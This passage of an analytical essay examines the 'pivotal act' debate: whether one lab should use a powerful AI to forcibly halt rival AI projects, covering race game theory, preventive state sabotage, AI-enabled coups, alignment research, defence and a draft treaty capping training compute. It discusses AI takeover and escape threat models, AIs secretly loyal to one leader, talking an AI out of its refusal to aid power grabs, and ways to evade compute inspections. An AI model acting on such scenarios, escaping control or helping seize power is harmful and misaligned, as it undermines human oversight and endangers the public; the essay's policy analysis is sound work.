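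His reasoning has a gap, though, because it treats ability as a single scale, on which an AI is either too weak to help or strong enough to be dangerous. An AI could be far better than people at one task and helpless at most others. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but can't plan anything. Ngo similarly suggested in 2021 that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring any aims in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much different skills have in common, and that proving theorems draws on the same deep abilities as making tools and manipulating people. He conceded that a shallower system might prove one difficult theorem by memorizing a huge number of patterns.

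The Riemann proof supports Ngo in one respect, because an AI helped achieve something no mathematician had managed and did not try to take over the world. But Claude is a general model that also writes software and holds conversations, so the proof is poor evidence that an AI can have this mathematical skill without general abilities. Mathematical skill can also be dangerous, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used it to find weaknesses in internet cryptography.

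Another way around the dilemma is to run many copies of an AI, which could change the world without thinking of anything new. For example, a million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good programmer could inspect every widely used program for flaws. People know how to do this, but there are too few of them to check everything. The inspections would make it harder to steal a leading developer's model weights, but they wouldn't prevent a rival from training its own AI, so they fall short of a pivotal act.

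Yudkowsky also rules out having a powerful AI propose a plan that people check before carrying it out. He argues that a plan people couldn't have devised will rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't foresee all its effects. He even says that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

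Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking can be far easier than discovering. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a computer-checkable language, and according to Understanding AI, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several checking programs by the next day. They could trust the result without understanding how the proof worked. But a proof is correct if it follows certain formal rules, and nobody has formal rules for deciding whether a DNA sequence is harmless once a cell uses it. The claim is most likely to be true of plans whose effects depend on biology or on how people react.

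To prove Yudkowsky wrong, someone would have to name a task and show that a passively safe AI could do it, and that completing it would keep everyone from building a catastrophic AI for as long as necessary. The most promising candidates are probably tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, an AI might design a chip that reports large training runs to inspectors, and provide a proof that the design contains no hidden way to disable the reporting. But governments would still have to agree to install the chip, and a proof about the design wouldn't show whether a factory had followed it.

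Several weak acts might also succeed where one could not. If each delayed every dangerous project by two years and took one year to prepare, developers could repeat them indefinitely. Yudkowsky might answer that delays get harder to achieve as AGI gets cheaper. That is likely, but it doesn't make such a series impossible.

No one has found a weak pivotal act so far, but that is only modest evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky says people have looked. However, a commenter under Critch's post guessed that most people who believe in pivotal acts are unwilling to discuss them openly. If so, few outsiders have been able to suggest or criticize candidates.

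A pivotal act may also be possible without AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that, as far as he could tell, nothing people could do by themselves would be enough, and he thought Earth would never shut down progress in computing. He is now more willing to argue for stopping. With Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, he wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, argues that well-meaning developers shouldn't race to build superintelligence first, because no one knows how to make it do what they intend. It says that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard", and that the main obstacle is world leaders who don't see the danger.

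Another page on the site, *Aligned to whom?*, advises those leaders to ban superintelligence internationally and decide later what to do with a safe one. Such a ban would not by itself meet the condition that *AGI Ruin* set for lifting the deadline, a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software. If chips and algorithms kept improving, weaker and weaker groups could break the ban, and it would get harder to enforce. Arbital would presumably class the ban as borderline, like the world government that monitors dangerous technologies.

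## What planning a pivotal act does to rivals and to power

A laboratory planning a pivotal act would have to recruit people and prepare for years, and others would react to the plan long before anyone carried it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) argued that these reactions make it a bad plan. He had heard the case for it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. They wanted one developer to use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch uses "force" broadly to include hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns to get them closed by legal means, and threatening to do such things.

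### Inside the laboratory

A laboratory planning a pivotal act would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, or at least to tolerate colleagues who did. Critch expects them to have trouble cooperating with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions to stop wanting to help. As the staff grows, people leave for other employers, newcomers arrive with more conventional opinions, and longtime staff start to wonder who might betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or prepare a defence.

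Critch offers these as predictions and doesn't name any laboratory where they have happened. The pressure to act quickly is the most worrying, because Yudkowsky's plan needs an AI that behaves well on the first real attempt, and people who fear losing their only chance are poor judges of whether the AI is ready.

### Whether the first developer has to do it

Critch accepts most of the reasoning that leads to a pivotal act. He agrees that a badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer must therefore stop the other projects itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential people who had doubted they were possible. Those people could then help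 regulate the technology.

He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as electromagnetic-pulse weapons that need no nuclear explosion, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build these weapons.

A commenter under the post replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts usually think that most organisations don't care about the danger, and calling it a job for the United Nations doesn't help someone who can't get the UN to care. Another commenter said that a group with more political ability needs less technical power, and vice versa. Critch liked this framing, which makes the dispute about predicting how far, and how soon, evidence can persuade governments.

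The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline gives each side some evidence. It shows that demonstrating a dangerous skill can prompt officials to act. But the order lasted only 18 days and could not cover Chinese models, so it fell far short of stopping every dangerous project.

### The race in numbers

Critch also worries that some competitors will learn of the plan, perhaps from departing staff, and fear for their property and even their physical safety. They will also be more eager to win, because the winner would decide everyone else's future.

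A small game shows how this could change their behaviour. Two equally good laboratories are racing. Winning is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both. If both take care, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A laboratory that rushes against a careful rival raises its chance to 70 percent, but adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If coming second is worth *s*, the average payoffs against a careful rival are

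care = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

rush = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*) − 0.1

If the winner leaves the loser alone and second place is worth 0.5, taking care is worth 0.75 and rushing is worth 0.665. If the winner shuts the loser down and second place is worth −0.5, taking care is worth 0.25 and rushing is worth 0.395. Rushing becomes the better choice once second place is worth less than about 0.13.

The rival can rush too. If both laboratories rush, each again has an even chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent if their risks are independent. The table shows one laboratory's payoff in each case.

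| Value of second place | This laboratory | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | takes care | 0.750 | 0.485 |
| 0.5 | rushes | 0.665 | 0.418 |
| −0.5 | takes care | 0.250 | −0.145 |
| −0.5 | rushes | 0.395 | 0.013 |

Whatever its rival does, each laboratory does better by being careful if second place is worth 0.5, and by rushing if it is worth −0.5. In the second case, both rush and end up with almost nothing, although both would have preferred that neither rush. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

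*Claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether plans for a pivotal act could drive a race, works through a similar game in general terms. In one version, each developer who accelerates adds a separate probability *p* of catastrophe, and a developer who holds back while the other accelerates always comes second. Accelerating in response to a rival then pays only if

(1 − *p*)(1 + *m*) > 1 + *s*

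where *m* is the average of the values of first and second place. A credible plan to shut down the loser lowers *s*. It lowers the right side by more than the left, because *s* makes up only half of *m*, so the condition becomes easier to meet.

The idea that hostility makes a race more dangerous predates Critch's post. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each team minds another winning. A plan to shut down the losers would presumably increase that enmity.

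People also seem to take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum private risk was 90 percent, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The stakes were tiny compared with those of a real race, but the result suggests that a threat from the leader would do the most harm among the laboratories trailing it.

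### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that rivals know about the plan and believe it, and that second place would otherwise be fairly comfortable. If companies and governments already expect the winner to take everything, a pivotal act plan adds little to their fear. In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal act philosophy, yet they have raced each other ever since.

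The size of the risk matters too. In the game with the threat of a shutdown, rushing against a careful rival stops paying once it adds more than about 19 percent to the chance of catastrophe. More elaborate models disagree about whether danger restrains racers:

- **High risk can stop a race.** *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.
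- **Self-interest can favour a halt.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country that races and wins a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and argues that countries could prefer a moratorium for selfish reasons. In its model, a country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage.
- **Players race anyway.** In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes everything and a catastrophe hits everyone. Waiting doesn't protect a player from a rival's mistake, so players race however large the catastrophe would be.

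The last model is the bleakest, and its assumptions most resemble a world in which developers expect a pivotal act. A developer who wants others to slow down has a strong reason not to make the race look winner-takes-all.

The game's most important omission is what happens after somebody wins, and including it would help Yudkowsky's case. If a careful winner leaves the other developers running, one of them may cause a catastrophe later, a risk that a successful pivotal act would remove. On the numbers above, the race has a 19 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so it would be the safer course if the later risk were higher than that. With five developers who each had a 10 percent risk per year, as in the earlier illustration, the combined risk would pass 19 percent within the first year. Critch's point about racing is therefore not decisive without his claim that outsiders can reduce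 the later risk.

Yudkowsky, however, puts the danger far above 10 percent. Anyone who agreed with him would have no reason to rush, but the rivals he worries about don't agree. If he is right about the danger, frightening them into going faster is about the worst thing a careful laboratory could do.

### Why other states might attack first

Governments would react as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another use AI to gain lasting dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state with a superintelligence could overpower its rivals if it controlled the system, and would endanger them too if it lost control. Either way, the rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

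They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert tampering and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Under the nuclear doctrine, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first, to stop the other from finishing its AI.

A plan to disable everyone else's AI is a bid for dominance, whatever its purpose. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. There is little reason to expect Russia to trust an American company more. A company also has no army, and its own government could close it down before any foreign government got involved.

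Critics doubt that sabotage would work as reliably as the three expect, first because a state may not know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that spies who watch chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials in two administrations. A state might therefore attack a rival that was only expanding its cloud services, or fail to notice a project that was nearing superintelligence.

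Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human help would be a clear enough line to draw. They say most projections give such a project months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also think deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the victim of such an attack would notice it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that fully automated research is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly until then.

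Stopping a project is also harder than damaging it. Developers who notice tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that without nuclear weapons neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. These are good objections to relying on MAIM to keep the peace, but they are less reassuring for a company planning a pivotal act, because if its lead is only a few months, its rivals might only need to delay it.

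States may also be too frightened to attack. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider preventive war unlikely, but they think a country is relatively more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A pivotal act fits the first case rather well, so the greater danger of war may come from the leading country trying to keep others from catching up.

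Even if sabotage mostly fails, the fear of it could make a crisis worse. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as another prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons or a possible first strike to the model makes this worse, while adding shared dangers such as misalignment can create room for cooperation.

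Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right, but the existing dangers are a reason not to add more. Mazarr doubts that a sudden grab for power will be possible, since he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. In that case other states would have less reason to attack, but a pivotal act would also be much harder to perform, because largely the same conditions make the act feasible and a preventive attack tempting.

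A laboratory that still wanted to go ahead would have to keep its plan secret. Secrecy might avoid provoking an attack, but fewer people could check the AI or object to the plan, and rivals who discovered it would have every reason to assume the worst. An agreement between governments would at least make the threat public. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His proposal is closer to what Critch accepts than to a laboratory acting alone, because governments would use the force and everyone would know the rule beforehand.

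### Who would hold the power afterwards

An AI that could stop every AI project, including those that governments wanted to protect, could probably also take power from those governments. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could defeat the attempt if enough of them refused. AI systems could do their work instead. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AIs that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems.

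A pivotal act depends on sole access, since it has to happen before anyone else catches up. It also needs an AI that will use force against people who have not agreed to it. An obvious protection against coups is to train AIs to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, but an AI trained this way would have good reason to refuse a pivotal act. To get its cooperation, the developer would have to weaken the protection or persuade the AI that this case was different, and a would-be dictator would try to do the same.

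Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepts that the moral hazard is enormous. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI, but since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever can prevent a catastrophe, and that those people must then avoid deciding what the future looks like. In his view, they should first end the period in which someone could destroy the world with AI, and only then, without hurrying, pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral views to develop. Soares thinks permanently fixing today's values would be a tragedy, whether they belonged to a company, a nation or all of humanity, just as it would have been if the Romans had fixed theirs.

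This is a serious answer to the charge that a pivotal act is just a takeover. Someone can prevent one kind of technology from being built without choosing everyone's religion or form of government. But enforcing such a ban would be hard to separate from governing. The enforcers would have to decide, possibly for decades, which computers were dangerous, who could have exceptions and when the danger was over. Those decisions would make some countries richer and stronger than others, even if the enforcers had no wish to rule anyone.

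Soares trusts the group mostly because of its character. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own views on the future. He also expects anyone competent enough to solve alignment to be more likely than most to see why they should give the power up. He may well be right about his colleagues, but researchers don't necessarily control their company, and a company may not be able to resist its government. If Critch is right about recruitment, a project built around shutting others down by force would also tend to attract people who are comfortable with force.

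Nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. If a court or an army could force the group to hand over power, some rival government could probably have prevented the act. So any limits would have to be in place before the act. The developer could train the AI to carry out the shutdown and refuse all other orders, but whoever controls the training could retrain it, and outsiders would have to inspect the system to know that the limit was real. The developer could also give several governments a key each, so that the AI acted only when all of them agreed. That would be a much stronger guarantee, though any one of them could then block the act.

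Enforceable limits would also make the race less dangerous. In the game above, a laboratory facing a careful rival no longer gains by rushing once second place is worth more than about 0.13. A laboratory might value second place that highly, even if its project were shut down, as long as its owners kept their wealth and their country kept its independence. But rivals must decide whether to rush before they learn whether the winner will keep its word, so a promise that nobody can enforce will do little to slow them. Sharing control early would make the promise believable. Many institutions would then decide whether to shut projects down, which is close to what Critch wanted.

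## Whether a pivotal act is needed: gradual help, defence and agreements

A pivotal act makes sense only if no gentler measure would keep later developers from causing a catastrophe. Some of Yudkowsky's critics would use the first safe AIs for research and defence, and Critch would divide the work of stopping dangerous projects among many institutions. Yudkowsky and his colleagues now favour an international ban, which would not require a safe superintelligence.

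### Many small reductions in risk

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that powerful AIs could well disempower humanity on purpose, possibly in a sudden coup, and that governments might handle the danger badly even if everyone agreed it was real. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could reduce the risk in several ordinary ways, none of which would have to be decisive on its own.

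Aligned AIs could advance alignment research and help demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI might do. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Christiano doesn't define the term, but easy profits, idle computers and unpatched software would presumably count. If aligned AIs have already fixed the software and taken the profits, a later rogue AI has less to exploit.

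These measures would lower each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe. That can be enough, but only if it happens early. In the earlier example where everyone's risk halved each year, most of the total risk came in the first year.

Using up free energy also requires aligned AIs that can compete with unaligned ones. If safety makes an AI slower or weaker, a careless developer's AI may take the profits and find the software flaws first. Some people who share Yudkowsky's outlook think that even an aligned AI as capable as the strongest unaligned one would have to perform a pivotal act immediately. That follows only if attackers have an advantage over equally capable defenders, which is a separate dispute.

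*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act", because nobody knows what form the protection will take. But it keeps Yudkowsky's requirement that someone build an aligned AI capable enough to be used in such a system.

### Using AI to speed up alignment research

Ngo had similarly suggested in 2021 that an AI could help people solve alignment faster. Yudkowsky thought this would be riskier than having an AI engineer nanomachines, because of the skills it would require.

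Christiano disagrees mainly about timing. He expects AIs to propose ideas, find problems with them and suggest fixes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double that pace, they can also greatly speed up work on alignment. He also thinks people could check the results, since verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research.

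He admits that the same AIs would speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment is *A* years from a solution and catastrophically dangerous AI is *C* years away. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and of other AI research by *c*, alignment comes first only if

*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*, or equivalently *a*/*c* > *A*/*C*

If *A* is ten years and *C* is five, an AI that makes both kinds of research five times as fast shortens *A* to two years and *C* to one, so the danger still arrives first. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as capability research. It may well speed up less, because a developer can measure a gain in capability with a test, while a failure of alignment may stay hidden until the AI is powerful. But a developer with a comfortable lead could assign most of its AIs to alignment and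 hold back its other research.

Scher and colleagues argue that the first AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment, and that stronger ones would be more likely to succeed but also more dangerous if misaligned. Researchers would need either AIs that were already aligned or a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. They accept that having AIs solve alignment might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now.

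Yudkowsky's objection is strongest if someone asks a single brilliant AI for a complete solution, and weaker if many limited AIs do small tasks that people can check. Even a complete solution would protect the world only from the AIs of developers who used it. A cheap, published method would help a well-meaning laboratory like the one in Yudkowsky's example, but it would not stop someone who wanted an AI for conquest.

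### Preparing society while the lead lasts

Others would put more effort into surviving the spread of dangerous AI than into preventing it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that controlling which AIs exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of spread.

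Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains why the spread is so hard to stop. Chip controls can limit who trains the best model, but a terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching a given level soon falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

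She therefore treats the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to teach power grid operators about coming attacks, build AI defences into common software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop broader vaccines and ways to produce them quickly. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In cybersecurity, where open-weight models trail by six to seven months, a forecast six months ahead of the first capable model would give defenders about a year.

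A year is a short time to change how hospitals and power companies work. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks worked only because finished fixes had not yet reached users. OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone a similar head start when they announced that there were weaknesses in cryptography without revealing what they were. This will help only organisations that switch away from the weak cryptography in time.

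Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up. They argue that some technologies favour the attacker, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, AIs might be able to attack critical systems before defenders finish protecting them. Scher and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to invent kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for.

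Toner would accept much of this. She doesn't promise that adaptation will work, and she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful about adapting to an AI that tries to take over, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her plan is a good answer to people who want to restrict AI indefinitely because of terrorists, but it barely addresses Yudkowsky's argument.

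### Whether attack beats defence

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre tried to work out what would have to be true for a pre-emptive pivotal act to be necessary. Wars between powerful AIs would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapon would have to be cheap or easy to develop in secret. If defence were easier than attack, people could build defences instead.

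Tyre considers these conditions plausible because an attacker chooses the weapon. Defenders might learn to stop nanotechnology, but an AI would then attack in some other way. If there were ten kinds of attack, and defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of being able to stop each, they would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of being able to stop all ten.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies similar reasoning to AIs that obey their owners. Such AIs could make computer networks much more secure, but an owner could get around these defences by telling an AI to hide, build robot factories underground or far from Earth, and improve itself until it found an attack that worked. The post compares this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine nuclear-armed countries. It suggests that a handful of governments with superintelligences might coexist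 for a while, but not indefinitely.

The post also summarises Steven Byrnes's 2022 argument, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Byrnes reached similar conclusions but worried that misaligned AGIs might attack before society has strengthened its defences, perhaps by setting off a nuclear war. The post argues that this is less likely because developers will probably get the first AGIs to follow instructions.

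An attacker usually has more to do than these arguments assume. A surprise attack on one rival is not enough if others can retaliate, and a hidden factory still needs materials, energy and time while other people's AIs are looking for it. Christiano expects earlier AIs to transform research and development before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, which would leave defenders much stronger than in Yudkowsky's stories. He adds that those earlier AIs might instead kill people in more ordinary ways.

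The writers also assume different speeds of progress, and this explains much of their disagreement.

| Writer or post | Pace of progress | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as Christiano reads him | Sharp jumps in ability | AI becomes deadly before it is much help with alignment |
| Christiano | Gradual improvement, but from large effects to a transformed world in years or even months | AI helps with research and defence before it can overpower everyone |
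| Toner | A gap of months or years before each capability spreads | Society can prepare, unless progress is very fast |
| *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* | Fairly slow at first, then fast self-improvement | A pivotal act is bloody, but waiting leads to war |
| Byrnes, as the same post describes him | Dangerous AGIs arrive before defences are ready | Early attacks could succeed |
| Scher and colleagues | Uncertain, but AIs that automate research could produce superintelligence in months or a few years | Governments should halt development beforehand |

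Christiano's "gradual" change is still too fast for Toner's plan to work. If the world changes beyond recognition within months, hospitals will not have time to replace their computers, even if AIs have time to help with research. The Riemann proof also came years earlier than forecasters expected, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on forecasts.

### Critch's pivotal process

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no passively safe AI could perform a pivotal act. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that no single laboratory should attempt one, because an act that large is bound to be dangerous. He wants many states and companies to bring about the same result in stages, which he calls a *pivotal process*.

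Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a worldwide network of emitters would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if companies designed the emitters and different governments chose to install them. He thinks the process would be harder to coordinate but safer, because the world would change a piece at a time and no laboratory would alarm its rivals by planning to do everything itself. He doesn't claim that the immune system would be enough or that humanity will manage to build it.

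Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds mild only because Critch left the enforcement vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said that until Critch answered, nobody could tell whether the plan was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

Other commenters found practical problems. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still need an explosive charge, so the network would amount to missiles that fire when software detects a suspicious computer. If the computer were in Russia and the missile in the United States, a false alarm could start a war. False alarms would also be common. With a billion computers and one false alarm per million each day, the system would attack a thousand harmless machines daily. Another commenter argued that software able to recognise rogue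 AIs would be complicated, and therefore vulnerable to hacking by the AIs it was meant to detect.

Yudkowsky is right that Critch had not shown his plan to be less coercive. But many owners would control the emitters, so no single group could use them against everyone else, and that matters even if the emitters are just as destructive. The main difficulty, which any treaty also faces, is what to do about a country that declines to take part. If the other countries respect its decision, a rogue AI can run there. If they don't, they are again using force on people who never agreed to it.

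### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a detailed draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

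The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only approved methods |
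| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | The chips must be at a registered site open to inspection |
| Running existing models | Allowed if inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about three times the permitted compute to train V3, the base model for R1. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which name a level of training compute to ban. MIRI's is the lowest at 10²⁴ FLOP, one of the others is 10²⁵, and two are 10²⁷. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its limit is cautious because nobody knows how much training produces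 a dangerous AI.

The cluster limit is meant to slow cheating. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could reliably find clusters of that size. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cheater might also spread one training run over many small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this tactic. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheater might evade the providers.

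### Why the treaty would restrict research

Better algorithms would weaken all of these limits. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of *r*, then a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take only 10²² after

log(100) / log(*r*) years

This is 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 1.1 years if *r* is 60. Anyone with 16 H100s could then do in a week what the treaty was meant to prevent.

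Limits on computing alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimates how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under various caps. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. It leaves researchers free to work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

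To enforce this, governments would interview AI researchers, track their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. Barnett warns that tracking people will achieve much less once AIs can do the research.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a general objection to such measures. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, and that effort was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. MIRI hopes that AI chips can play the same part. That would work only if the research restrictions held too, for the reason given in Toner's comparison with shrinking amounts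 of uranium.

### What it would do about distillation

The draft has no article on distillation, but it counts any further training of an existing model towards the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* shows that it is the only one of the four proposals to set a numerical threshold for banning such training. The draft also lists "data generation" among the methods for creating leading models, and its commentary suggests that members could stop non-members from using their AI services.

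Most distillation would fall well below the limits, though. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so teaching a 32-billion-parameter student with the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek distilled from R1 takes about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10²⁰ operations

That is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins. Muennighoff and colleagues used seven chip-hours to train s1, which is about 10¹⁹ operations, or a thousandth of that level. Under the treaty, anyone could go on copying today's models into other existing models without telling an inspector.

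This would matter little if governments adopted the treaty early enough, because students rarely do much better than their teachers and the treaty would prevent anyone from building a stronger teacher to copy. But if a dangerous model already existed, it would matter a great deal. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so no country could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to monitor how people used such a model, and if they let it answer customers' questions, those answers could become training data too.

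In August 2026 Barnett still assumed that existing models were not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption has become harder to justify since unreleased models found weaknesses in internet cryptography.

### From pivotal acts to a ban

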